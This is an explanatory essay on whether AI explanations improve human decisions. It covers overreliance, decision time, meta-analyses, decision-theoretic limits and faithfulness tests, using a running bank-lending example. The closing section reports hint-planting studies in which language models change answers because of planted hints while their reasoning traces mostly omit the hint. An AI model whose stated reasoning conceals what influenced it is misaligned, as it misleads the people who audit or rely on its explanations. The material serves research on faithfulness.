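An explanation can save time by making advice quicker to check, or by leading the user to stop checking. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue that people choose whether to check by weighing the effort against the benefit, often without being aware of it.

A simple version of this account fits in one line. Suppose the advice is right with probability p, a correct decision is worth b, and checking costs c in time and effort but always leads to the right answer. Relying on the advice earns pb on average, and checking earns b − c. Checking therefore pays if

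c < (1 − p)b

If the advice is right 80% of the time and a correct decision is worth £10, checking is worthwhile as long as it costs less than £2. If the advice is right 98% of the time, the limit falls to 20p, so people have good reason to check better systems less. An explanation that makes an answer easier to check lowers the cost of checking. An explanation that only makes the system look reliable raises the user's estimate of how often the advice is right, and the user may stop checking even though the advice is no better.

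Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account on 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was usually right. Some participants also saw the suggested path drawn on the maze, and if the suggestion was wrong, the path ran through a wall. On small and medium mazes, the drawn path made no clear difference to overreliance. On the largest, with 50 squares on each side, it reduced overreliance, presumably because following a line was much easier than searching the maze. Written directions ("left, up, right") did not reduce it at any size. When the path changed colour after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, although only 15 people saw that version. People also relied on wrong suggestions less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent.

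The last experiment measured effort by how much pay participants would give up for an explanation. Participants chose between solving a maze with the suggestion alone for 100 credits and solving one with an explanation for less. The researchers adjusted the lower offer after each choice to find the amount at which a participant valued both options equally. People gave up about 17 credits more for a drawn path on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a drawn path than for written directions. This is a better measure of effort than a rating because participants have to give up credits for an explanation, not just say they want it. However, the study's main outcome was overreliance, so it does not show how many minutes an explanation saved.

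Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the user verify the AI's answer, and that explanations rarely allow this. They list 29 results from earlier experiments and ask whether people with AI support did better than both people alone and the AI alone. People with AI support did better in all five cases where Fok and Weld judged that the explanation allowed verification. People with AI support did better in only three of the other 24 cases, and in those three they also did better when the AI gave no explanation.

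There is some reason to doubt so clean a split, because Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, after the results were published. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) points out that this line of research has lacked a formal measure of whether a justification helps users tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Still, the idea explains why a drawn path helps in a maze while a list of influential words does little for someone judging whether a film review is positive. The system may have missed the review's conclusion even if every word it lists appears in the review.

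Even in a maze, checking the system's explanation doesn't always help. If the path it gives goes through a wall, the explanation is wrong, but the exit may still be the right one, so the user has to solve the maze from scratch and saves no time. If the task is to find the nearest of three exits, a path to one of them is not much use. Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest path to each.

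Lending is much less like a maze, because nothing in Dana's file can settle whether she will repay. Fok and Weld note that of two borrowers with identical applications, one may default and the other repay. The reviewer can verify smaller things, such as whether the missed payments are really Dana's and whether the debt figure is current. An explanation that led the reviewer straight to such a mistake would be a legitimate way to save time. But improving discernment as much as explanation B does would be difficult in lending.

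A company can look for signs that reviewers are checking the AI's advice by timing their decisions on right and wrong advice separately. Someone who checks can accept right advice quickly but has to work out the answer when the advice is wrong. With explanation B, the average of 4 minutes might be made up of 3 minutes on right recommendations and 8 on wrong ones. A reviewer who has stopped checking would take a minute on either. Equal times suggest that reviewers do no extra work when the advice is wrong, though they may still be checking carefully and missing the errors.

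### What timed experiments have found

The form of an explanation can greatly affect how long a decision takes. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a decision, saw the system's suggestion and decided again. Compared with a suggestion alone, the second decision took 1.9 times as long when highlighting marked the important features, 3.2 times as long when a bar chart showed their importance, and 4.0 times as long when a text described it.

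Participants also took only about half as long (54%) when the system agreed with their first choice. This can distort comparisons between systems. Suppose people take 60 seconds when the system disagrees with them and 32 when it agrees. If a new version agrees with them 80% of the time instead of 50%, the average falls from 46 seconds to 38 without any effect from the explanations. Checking advice more carefully when it contradicts one's own view is sensible, but it means that users will do little to check a mistake they share with the system.

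Extra time does not guarantee better answers. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) asked people to work out from explanations which goal an AI agent was pursuing. The correlation between a person's total time and accuracy was 0.325, so time accounted for about a tenth of the variation in accuracy. Slow people may have been thinking carefully or just confused.

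Doctors showed a similar pattern on a more realistic task. In 2022, 220 US doctors, 132 of them radiologists, each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI system. They examined each image first, then saw advice that was right in about three cases out of four. Half of the explanations marked the suspicious areas of the X-ray with boxes, and the rest compared the X-ray with a typical example of the suggested diagnosis.

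| | Boxes on the X-ray | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds on the advice, when right | 19.0 | 22.7 |
| Seconds on the advice, when wrong | 19.6 | 23.5 |
| Correct diagnoses, when advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnoses, when advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The boxes saved about four seconds per case and led to more correct diagnoses when the advice was right. When it was wrong, the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Doctors spent almost exactly as long on wrong advice as on right advice, and with either explanation they reached the correct diagnosis in only about a quarter of the cases where the advice was wrong. With boxes they agreed with the advice faster, whether it was right or wrong, so they probably saved part of the time by checking less. No group saw the advice without an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether either kind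 of explanation saved time compared with the advice alone.

### Time pressure and deliberate delays

If people stop checking an AI's advice when checking takes too much time or effort, a deadline should make them check even less. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) gave people logic puzzles in which they used a set of rules to choose medicines for sick aliens. In the main experiment, with 316 participants, half of the groups saw timers, including one for a recommended 60 seconds per puzzle. Some people saw the system's recommendation and explanation at once, and others only after giving their own answer. The best medicine scored 1 and an acceptable but inferior one scored 0.5. Overreliance here means following a recommendation that was wrong or inferior.

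| | Average score | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice first, no timer | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
| Advice first, timer | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Own answer first, no timer | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
| Own answer first, timer | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

When people saw the advice first, the timer cut the time per puzzle by almost half and barely changed their scores. Those two measures miss the rise in overreliance, which was 18 percentage points. About 40% of recommendations were wrong or inferior, so people followed roughly seven more bad recommendations in every 100 puzzles. As at the bank, whether the extra speed was worth it depends on the consequences of a bad prescription.

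People may also keep working fast after a deadline is lifted. In an earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, the timer appeared or disappeared every five minutes, and people who had worked under it once stayed fast after it was gone.

Asking for the user's own answer first is one cognitive forcing function, a design that makes people think before they can rely on advice. *To Trust or to Think* tested three of these on 199 people, who had to identify the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a photographed meal and choose a replacement. One design asked for their own answer first, another showed the advice only on request, and the third made them wait 30 seconds for it. The advice came from a simulated system that was right about the ingredient 75% of the time.

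When the system was wrong, people with an ordinary explanation found the right ingredient in 8% of cases, compared with 27% for people with a forcing design and 49% for people with no AI support. Across all cases, though, the forcing designs made no significant difference, with 57% of ingredients right against 56% with ordinary explanations. These averages imply that accuracy when the system was right fell from about 72% to 67%, which cancelled most of the gain. A 30-second wait adds 50 minutes per 100 cases, so it is worthwhile only if accepting wrong advice does much more harm than rejecting right advice.

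Participants rated the task about as difficult with the forcing designs as without them (2.84 and 2.86 out of 5), but they found the system more complex. When the advice was wrong, they did worse with the designs they liked better.

More recent evidence suggests that a useful interruption can be very short. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, 400 people first worked alone on two law school admission questions and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two photographs of jars. A control group then saw advice from GPT-4o with an explanation. For the other groups, the researchers added a one-sentence reminder to verify the advice, highlighted the words where the model's uncertainty was high, or removed the final answer so that people had to work it out from the argument.

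People took the most time when the answer was removed, nearly twice as long as the control group on the jars. The reminder added hardly any time and worked best on the law questions. Among people who had first disagreed with the system, it raised the share who switched to right advice from 66% to 71% and lowered the share who switched to wrong advice from 56% to 44%. Discernment in these disagreements therefore rose from 0.10 to 0.27. It was 0.21 with the answer removed and 0.14 with highlighting.

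None of the changes clearly improved people's ability to tell good advice from bad on the jars, so the result for the reminder rests on two questions that people saw once each. The researchers suspect that users would learn to ignore a reminder that appears every time, and a reviewer at a bank would see it on every file.

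## Effectiveness: whether decisions get better

Even if users accept more advice or decide faster, the bank still needs to know whether their decisions improve. Effectiveness is the size of that improvement relative to some alternative. Researchers have compared explained advice with three alternatives: the person alone, the person with unexplained AI advice, and the AI alone.

### Better than what?

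Suppose the bank's reviewer would decide 64 of 100 applications correctly on her own, and the system's recommendations are correct for 80. The results with explanations A and B are the same as before.

| | AI-only support | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 70 | 71 | 87 |
| Compared with the reviewer alone (64) | +6 | +7 | +23 |
| Compared with AI-only support (70) | – | +1 | +17 |
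| Compared with the system alone (80) | −10 | −9 | +7 |

A supplier could truthfully say that reviewers make seven more correct decisions per hundred with explanation A than without the product, but six of those seven come from the recommendation itself. Only the comparison with AI-only support shows how much the explanation adds.

The comparison with the system alone tests for complementary performance, in which a person and a system together do better than either would alone. The reviewer and the system achieve it only with explanation B.

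Complementary performance, in which people with AI advice do better than either people or the system alone, does not imply that explanations helped. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people answer law school admission test questions and judge whether reviews were positive, with advice from a system about as accurate as they were. The advice led to complementary performance, but people who also saw explanations did not do detectably better than those who saw only the advice. Explanations raised accuracy when the system was right and lowered it when the system was wrong.

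### Liking an explanation and choosing well

A film recommendation can only be judged by what the viewer thinks after watching the film. Tintarev and Masthoff therefore adopted the two ratings from Bilgic and Mooney's book study, in which people rated an item from the explanation alone and again after trying it or reading about it. They averaged the absolute difference between the two ratings, so a smaller average means a more effective explanation.

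The four experiments each had between 33 and 48 participants. One group read a plain description of an item's features, such as a camera's type, brand and price. Another read a description tailored to the features each person had said mattered most. Everyone also rated how good the explanation was, and both ratings used a seven-point scale.

| | Gap, plain | Gap, tailored | Liking, plain | Liking, tailored |
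|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, first experiment | 1.14 | 1.40 | 2.50 | 3.09 |
| Films, second experiment | 0.96 | 1.33 | 2.72 | 3.31 |
| Cameras | 1.14 | 1.88 | 2.38 | 3.27 |
| Short films | 1.78 | 1.69 | 3.51 | 3.21 |

In the first three experiments, people preferred the tailored descriptions but judged the items less accurately with them. Both differences were clearly beyond chance only in the camera experiment. One possible reason is that people don't know which facts would help them judge. A tailored description may also raise false expectations, for example by naming a viewer's favourite actor who has only a minor part in the film.

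People could decline to rate an item if they felt they knew too little about it. With the tailored descriptions, 1.6% of camera ratings were missing, compared with 16.7% with the plain ones, so tailoring helped people form an opinion, though a less accurate one. The gap excludes missing ratings, which may make the plain descriptions look better than they were. But even if each missing rating counted as an error of three points, the average gap would still be smaller with plain descriptions (about 1.45) than with tailored ones (about 1.90).

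The short-film experiment was the only one in which people tried the items themselves instead of reading online reviews. The pattern disappeared in this experiment, perhaps because the tailored descriptions often named actors and directors nobody recognised. A third group, which learned only whether each film was on a list of the top 50 short films, had the smallest gap of all (1.09), although these people liked their explanations least and declined to rate 29% of the films.

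Tintarev and Masthoff suspect that this good result came partly from the measure. Someone who knows almost nothing about a film tends to choose the middle of the scale, and a first rating of 4 out of 7 can't be off by more than three points. An explanation that leaves people undecided can therefore seem effective, so a streaming service that uses this measure should also report how many people declined to rate and how the ratings were spread.

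### Adopting right advice and resisting wrong advice

When a task has right answers, researchers can look more closely at how advice changes decisions. They often aim for appropriate reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes as telling right advice from wrong and acting on the difference. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, measure it in two parts, using the answer a person gives before seeing the advice:

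relative AI reliance = switches to right advice / cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right

relative self-reliance = right answers kept / cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong

Suppose the bank's reviewer disagrees with the system on 40 of 100 applications before seeing its advice. The system is right in 28 of these cases, and she is right in the other 12. If she never changes an answer when the system agrees with her, the earlier figures for the bank work out as follows.

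| | AI-only support | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches to right advice, of 28 | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| Relative AI reliance | 29% | 57% | 86% |
| Right answers kept, of 12 | 10 | 3 | 11 |
| Relative self-reliance | 83% | 25% | 92% |

With explanation A, she adopts twice as much of the right advice but gives up most of her own right answers. This problem also shows up in discernment, but discernment counts every case, including those where she agreed with the system from the start. Schemmer and colleagues leave those cases out, as does the switch fraction.

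Neither measure counts the eight applications on which the reviewer and the system make the same mistake, though these account for eight of the nine wrong recommendations she accepts with explanation B. An explanation that exposed such shared mistakes would be very useful, but neither measure would reflect that.

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 199 people who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half of the participants saw only the system's prediction, and the others also saw the words that had influenced it highlighted. The researchers chose the reviews so that the system was right on exactly half of them. Highlighting raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, which is borderline significant (p = 0.05), while relative self-reliance fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, which could easily be due to chance.

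These averages imply that people without highlighting switched to right advice 30% of the time and to wrong advice 28% of the time, so they hardly distinguished the two. With highlighting, the figures were 39% and 31%. Accuracy fell by 1.6 percentage points after people saw plain advice and rose by 2.5 points after they saw highlighted advice. The difference between these changes was significant, but the two groups' final accuracy did not differ significantly (53.9% without highlighting and 56.3% with it).

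Other experiments have found less favourable results. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people shown similar examples adopted more right advice than people shown only feature-based explanations, but resisted wrong advice less than people shown no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. When the advice was wrong, people correctly overrode it 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without. The researchers found no evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

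### Pooling the experiments

Meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, so it can detect effects too small for any one study to detect. Because the studies use different tasks, researchers convert each result into a standardised mean difference, which is the difference between two groups' average accuracy divided by the standard deviation of accuracy among the people in them.

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) found nine usable articles for *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. People given AI advice with explanations did better than people working alone by 0.59 standard deviations. They did better than people given AI advice without explanations by only 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.30. The researchers estimated that the true effect of adding explanations in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74,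 which includes both considerable harm and considerable benefit.

Most participants in such experiments are laypeople recruited online, but a study of hospital clinicians found similar results. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients from case descriptions. Unaided, they were right 73.0% of the time. Advice from an ordinary AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with explanations, and that difference could be due to chance. The explanations therefore did little to reduce the harm from biased advice.

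Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. People with AI support did better than people alone, but on average worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, note that about half of these results involved explanations and explanations did not significantly improve decisions.

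*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) gives the most detailed estimate of what explanations add. It pools 33 studies from 27 articles and compares AI support that includes explanations with no support (about 4,600 participants) and with AI support without explanations (about 7,700).

| Explained advice compared with… | Standardised mean difference | 95% interval |
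|---|---|---|
| No support | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI-only support, all studies | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| AI-only support, studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| AI-only support, feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| AI-only support, similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| AI-only support, counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

The estimate of 0.09 is almost the same as the estimate of 0.07 from four years earlier. It reaches statistical significance because the additional evidence narrows the confidence interval.

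Haag also rated each study's risk of bias. A study might score badly if, for example, it did not report how it assigned people to groups, or if it excluded more than a tenth of its participants from the analysis. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger benefits, with estimates of 0.05 at low risk, 0.11 where there were some concerns, and 0.28 at high risk. Only four studies were at high risk, but without them the overall estimate falls to 0.07 and is no longer significant.

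The result for studies at low risk of bias makes a large average benefit from explanations unlikely. It does not show that explanations add nothing, because its interval also includes 0.09.

The differences between types of explanation could easily be due to chance (p = 0.49). Haag concludes that the type has no systematic effect on performance. This slightly overstates the evidence, because the intervals for examples and counterfactuals are wide enough to be consistent with a real difference. Haag suspects that how well an explanation's form suits the task matters more. The meta-analysis did not test this idea, but it would fit the maze experiments, in which a drawn path reduced overreliance on large mazes and written directions did not.

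The meta-analysis covered only tasks with right and wrong answers. It did not measure decision time, mental effort, trust or learning, so explanations could still help people reach equally good decisions faster. In some studies, the group with AI-only support also saw how confident the system was, which may have helped them and made the explanations look less useful. The analysis also did not set out to cover reasons written by language models, and Cohen and colleagues found large gains on logic questions with this type of explanation.

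### What an effect of 0.09 means

Suppose that reviewers' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. An effect of 0.09 is then 0.9 points, or nine more correct decisions per thousand. If the bank picked one reviewer at random from those with explanations and one from those without, the reviewer with explanations would be more accurate about 52.5% of the time, barely above the 50% expected if explanations made no difference. With an effect of 0.52, the figure would be about 64%.

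Getting nine more decisions right per thousand may still be worthwhile. A lender with a million applications a year would get 9,000 more of them right, which could easily justify the explanations if they cost little to produce and read. But each extra minute of reading per application would add nearly 17,000 hours of work a year.

The conversion into percentage points also depends on how many cases each person decides, because luck spreads the scores more widely in a short test. Suppose that reviewers average 70% and their true abilities have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If explanations raise the average by one point, the standardised effect is about 0.08 when each reviewer decides 16 cases and about 0.15 when each decides 100. An effect of 0.09 can therefore represent different gains in accuracy, so a company should ask for the raw percentages as well.

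Small effects help explain why experiments seem to contradict each other. A study would need about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.09. With 100 in each, as in the hotel-review experiment, it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 or more. Even if explanations had the same small benefit everywhere, studies of that size would produce a mixture of gains, losses and null results.

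### The most an ideal user could gain

When an explanation does little to improve decisions, it can mean that the explanation was poor, that people used it badly, or that there was little to gain. Jessica Hullman, Ziyang Guo and their colleagues use decision theory, the mathematics of choosing well under uncertainty, to separate these possibilities. They calculate how well an ideal user would do with the same information, then compare real people's performance with that limit.

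*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) treats the user as choosing between her own recommendation and the system's. In the bank example, the reviewer could get 80 applications right by always following the system. If she chose correctly in all 40 disagreements, she would get 92, missing only the eight applications on which both are wrong. Better choices could therefore add at most 12 correct decisions. With explanation B she gets 87, or 7 of the 12, while with explanation A she still gets fewer than 80.

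The same method shows why the reviewer falls short of the perfect chooser, who switches in 28 of the 40 disagreements. The reviewer switches in 10 with AI-only support and in 25 with either explanation. For each rate, one can calculate the best possible result from switching that often.

| | AI-only support | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 70 | 71 | 87 |
| Best possible at the same rate of switching | 74 | 89 | 89 |
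| Lost by switching too rarely | 18 | 3 | 3 |
| Lost by switching in the wrong cases | 4 | 18 | 2 |

With AI-only support, the reviewer errs mainly by following the system too rarely. Explanation A brings her overall rate of switching close to ideal, but she now follows the system in the wrong cases and loses nearly as much. A bank that checked only this rate would think that she relied on the system appropriately.

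The limit of 92 is realistic only if the files contain enough information to settle every disagreement, which is too much to expect in lending. So Guo and colleagues also calculate a more cautious limit by grouping similar cases and finding the best choice for each group.

They also object to judging reliance by whether the advice turned out to be right. If the system is right in nine out of ten cases of a certain kind and the reviewer has no better information, she should follow it in all ten. The usual definition would count following it in the one wrong case as overreliance, although she made the best choice available.

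This approach gives a different reason why explanations failed to help people with the law school questions in Bansal and colleagues' experiment. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that people relied too much on the system. People did rely on it more than an ideal user would, but this reduced their performance only slightly, and following it on the wrong questions reduced it far more. Making them more sceptical in general would therefore have helped little, and Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations should help users recognise where the system is likely to fail.

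Guo and colleagues prove in the 2025 paper that an ideal user gains nothing from an explanation computed from the case and the system's output. A SHAP attribution for Dana contains no information beyond her file, the model and its estimate, and an ideal user would already have drawn every useful conclusion from the file. Real people don't, so an explanation can help them only by helping them use the information they already have better.

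The researchers therefore propose three calculations. The first finds the most that any explanation could add, by comparing an ideal user who sees the whole case with one who knows only how common each outcome is. The second finds how much of that gain people's unaided decisions already capture. The third uses a randomised experiment to measure how much people improve with the explanation. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) uses a similar approach to find information in AI decisions that people don't use, and information in people's decisions that the AI doesn't use.

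Guo and colleagues applied the method to two earlier experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people judged whether reviews were positive. The explanations contained almost nothing useful that people had missed, and they changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. Applying the method beforehand could have saved the researchers from testing explanations that had little chance of helping.

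The other experiment, by Lai and Tan (2019), asked people to spot fake hotel reviews, which they did badly on their own. Highlighting the influential words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points compared with showing the system's verdict alone. But highlighting words at random raised it by 7, with a 95% interval from 3 to 10. Random highlights can't inform anyone about a review, so they most likely helped by persuading people to accept more advice from a system that was far more accurate than they were. The versions of the task in which people accepted more advice were also the ones in which they were more accurate. A gain in effectiveness therefore doesn't establish that the content of an explanation helped, so researchers should compare real explanations with meaningless ones as well as with none.

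The calculations are also relevant to Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help only if they let users verify the answer. Guo and colleagues disagree because a statement of the system's overall accuracy may help even though it doesn't let anyone verify a particular answer. If the accuracy is low, the statement may lead people to make better use of their own knowledge.

### Contesting, debugging and learning

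Defenders of explanations can reply that accuracy on the next case is too narrow a standard. If the bank refuses Dana, she needs an explanation to find out whether it used a wrong debt figure and to challenge the decision. An engineer may discover from an explanation that a model relies on something it should ignore. A trainee reviewer may learn from explanations and later make better decisions without the system. An explanation could help in any of these ways without improving the reviewer's accuracy on the case at hand.

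This is a good reason to keep explanations despite an average effect of 0.09, but it doesn't show that they succeed at these other purposes. Each purpose needs its own test. To test whether explanations help applicants contest decisions, the bank could count how many mistaken refusals they get overturned and how many correct refusals they challenge unsuccessfully, with and without an explanation. To test learning, it could assess trainees later without the system. Haag excluded studies that gave explanations only after each task, where they might have helped people with the next one, so the meta-analysis provides little evidence about learning.

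Guo and colleagues ran a small test of this kind for debugging. They trained one model on data that included toxic comments and another on data without them. A separate language model, standing in for a human judge, then had to decide which kind of training a model had received, using explanations that listed the most important features of the model's internal activity. Listing one or two features did not help, but listing five raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. An ideal user could have got almost all of the available benefit from three features, so the judge left much of it unused. Human engineers might do better or worse.

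Some people would say that the bank owes Dana its reasons even if she can do nothing with them. The bank would not fulfill that duty by improving decisions or by giving her a plausible reason that played no part in the refusal.

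## Convincing, faithful and correct explanations

Whether the bank gives Dana its real reasons is separate from whether it should have refused her. Suppose the system recommends refusal and the explanation cites her debts. The recommendation is correct if her risk of default is above the bank's 12% limit. The explanation is faithful if her debts did raise the system's estimate of that risk, and convincing if the reviewer believes it. Each of these can be true without the others, so eight combinations are possible.

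### Eight combinations at the bank

| Advice | Explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Faithful, convincing | The system relied on her debts, and the reviewer accepts the advice |
| Right | Faithful, unconvincing | The system relied on an odd but genuine pattern in her cash withdrawals, and the reviewer overrules it |
| Right | Unfaithful, convincing | The system relied on her postcode, but the explanation cites her debts, and the reviewer accepts the advice |
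| Right | Unfaithful, unconvincing | The explanation cites an irrelevant fact that the system never used, and the reviewer overrules good advice |
| Wrong | Faithful, convincing | The system relied on missed payments that belong to another customer, and the reviewer doesn't notice |
| Wrong | Faithful, unconvincing | The explanation reveals that the system relied on her postcode, and the reviewer overrules it |
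| Wrong | Unfaithful, convincing | The system relied on her postcode, but the explanation cites her debts, and the bank turns away a good customer |
| Wrong | Unfaithful, unconvincing | The reviewer overrules the advice, but engineers look for the fault in the wrong place |

The reviewer accepts the advice whenever the explanation is convincing, so her acceptance rate doesn't show whether explanations are faithful or correct. Correct decisions don't show that an explanation is faithful either, because she decides correctly in four of the eight rows and the explanation is faithful in only two of those.

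A faithful explanation of a bad decision would look like a failure on most of the measures a company collects. When the reviewer learns that the system refused Dana because of her postcode, she rejects the advice, spends longer on the file and probably reports less trust. The bank should want all of this. She now has a reason to doubt the system's advice on other files too, and she would have the same reason even if Dana's risk really were above 12%, because the system would have been right partly by luck. (Whether people's trust actually falls in such cases is a matter for experiments.)

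A faithful explanation gives no such protection when the missed payments are someone else's. It accurately reports what the system used and sounds reasonable, so the reviewer would find the mistake only by checking the records.

### Sound arguments that played no part in the decision

The hardest explanation to judge is one that supports a right answer with reasons the system didn't use. Suppose the system refused Dana because of her postcode, and a language model then explained the refusal by citing her large debts and several missed payments. Both facts are true, and together they justify the refusal.

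One view is that this is a serious defect, because an explanation has to report causes. Balog and Radlinski would call the text a justification. A reviewer who believed it would wrongly expect the system to approve Dana's neighbour, who has no debts. Dana might pay off her debts, reapply and be refused again. There is also a legal problem, because US credit law requires lenders to communicate their reasons for certain decisions, as *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) notes, and her debts were not the reason.

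The opposing view is that a justification is enough if the reader can check it. A mathematical proof is valid even if its author guessed the result first and found the argument later. In the maze experiments of Vasconcelos and colleagues, a drawn path that crossed no walls showed that the exit was right, however the system had found it. People's own explanations are mostly incomplete too, according to earlier work cited in *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations* (2024).

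The second view seems right for proofs and mazes, where the argument settles the answer and the reader only wants to know whether to accept it. It is much weaker in lending, where Dana's file can't show whether she will repay. Someone defending an approval could have cited her long employment instead. An argument written to fit a decision is little evidence that the decision was sound. It is also no guide to the next case, so anyone who wants to audit, repair or challenge the system needs to know what caused the decision.

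An explanation that gives a true cause may still not help the applicant. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family whose application for public housing failed under US rules. They had too many assets, and they also owned a suitable home, which alone disqualified them. A language model correctly explained that their assets exceeded the limit, but if they reduced their assets and reapplied, the home would still disqualify them.

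Arunkumar V calls the missing property recourse validity. An explanation has it if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision. The study scored explanations that 20 language models wrote for decisions made under seven sets of rules. When several reasons applied, whether an explanation named a true one did not help predict whether acting on it could work. For 37% of the explanations that named at least one complete reason, no change to the cited facts would have reversed the decision. A bank that wants to help Dana reapply should therefore test whether following its explanation would get her approved.

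### Why readers' approval cannot measure faithfulness

Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, distinguishes descriptive explanations from persuasive ones. A descriptive explanation matches the model as closely as its form allows. A persuasive explanation gives up some of that match to suit the reader's abilities, knowledge or preferences. If someone imitates a complex model with a decision tree 40 levels deep and then cuts it to ten levels so that people can read it, the shorter tree is persuasive by this definition, even if no one is trying to sell anything.

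Herman worries that researchers who ask people to evaluate explanations will reward those that fit people's expectations, even if they are less faithful. Journals publish the methods that score best, other researchers build on them, and the field moves towards explanations that readers like. One remedy Herman proposes is to produce the descriptive version first and simplify it in a separate step. If the bank's full tree agreed with its system on 97 of 100 applicants and the short one on 88, the bank would know that simplifying the tree had reduced agreement by nine applicants.

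Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness. Readers need an explanation because they don't know how the model reasoned, so they can't check whether the explanation matches that reasoning. Their approval therefore measures only how convincing the explanation is. It is also a poor guide to whether the model's output is right. In *HIVE* (2021), a study of explanations for image recognition, participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing.

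Comparing an explanation with reasons people wrote for the same case does not test faithfulness either, since a model may reach its answer in a way no person would. Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out using users' performance as a test. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would accept the answers with sensible-looking highlights and reject the others, so their discernment could approach 1 even though the highlights do not describe how the system works.

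The two researchers apply the same standard to models said to be readable by design, treating readability as a claim to test. This poses little problem for a small decision tree, whose rules are the whole model. But engineers had also described attention, the part of a language model that weights some words more than others, as readable by design, and later studies cast doubt on whether the weights explain the output.

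### Removing features and scrambling the model

Researchers can test an explanation without relying on human judgement by changing something and observing what the system does. For an attribution, the usual test is to remove the features it names as important. The explanation for Dana names her debts and missed payments, so a tester replaces both with average values and runs the system again. With the figures from the earlier example, her estimated risk falls from 18% to 7%. This 11-point drop, the amount the two facts accounted for, is called the explanation's comprehensiveness.

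The tester then keeps those two facts and replaces everything else with average values. The estimate is 19%, within a point of the original, so the named facts are almost enough to produce it. This property is called sufficiency. An explanation that named only Dana's long employment would fail both checks, because her estimate would barely move without that fact, from 18% to 19%, and would be 7% with that fact alone.

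Removal tests assume that each feature contributes independently, but Jacovi and Goldberg point out that this is often doubtful. Suppose a bank refuses anyone with debts above a limit and anyone with three missed payments, and an applicant has both. If the tester removes only the debts, the bank still refuses, so the debts appear irrelevant. The same happens with the missed payments. Both are real reasons, but the test shows this only if the tester removes them together. Removal can also create applicants unlike any in the model's training data, and the model's output for them may be erratic.

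Another test leaves Dana's application unchanged but replaces the numbers the model learned in training with random ones, then runs the explanation method again. The randomized model retains nothing about credit, so the explanation should change completely. If it still highlights her debts, the highlighting must come from the application or the explanation method. Passing this test proves little, since an explanation can depend on the model and still misdescribe it. The test also doesn't suit a language model's written reasons, because a randomized language model writes gibberish.

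### Planting a hint

Researchers can test a reasoning trace by introducing something that may influence the model's answer and checking whether the trace mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) asked each of 12 language models a multiple-choice question, then repeated the question with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured that answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted the hint as an influence and checked whether the trace acknowledged it.

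The approach goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023). By Young's account, they found that models could be swayed by suggested answers, or by a pattern in the position of the right answers, without ever mentioning these in their reasoning. Chen and colleagues (2025) used six kinds of hint. Young reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chen and colleagues also trained models in a way that led them to exploit hints more often, and the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

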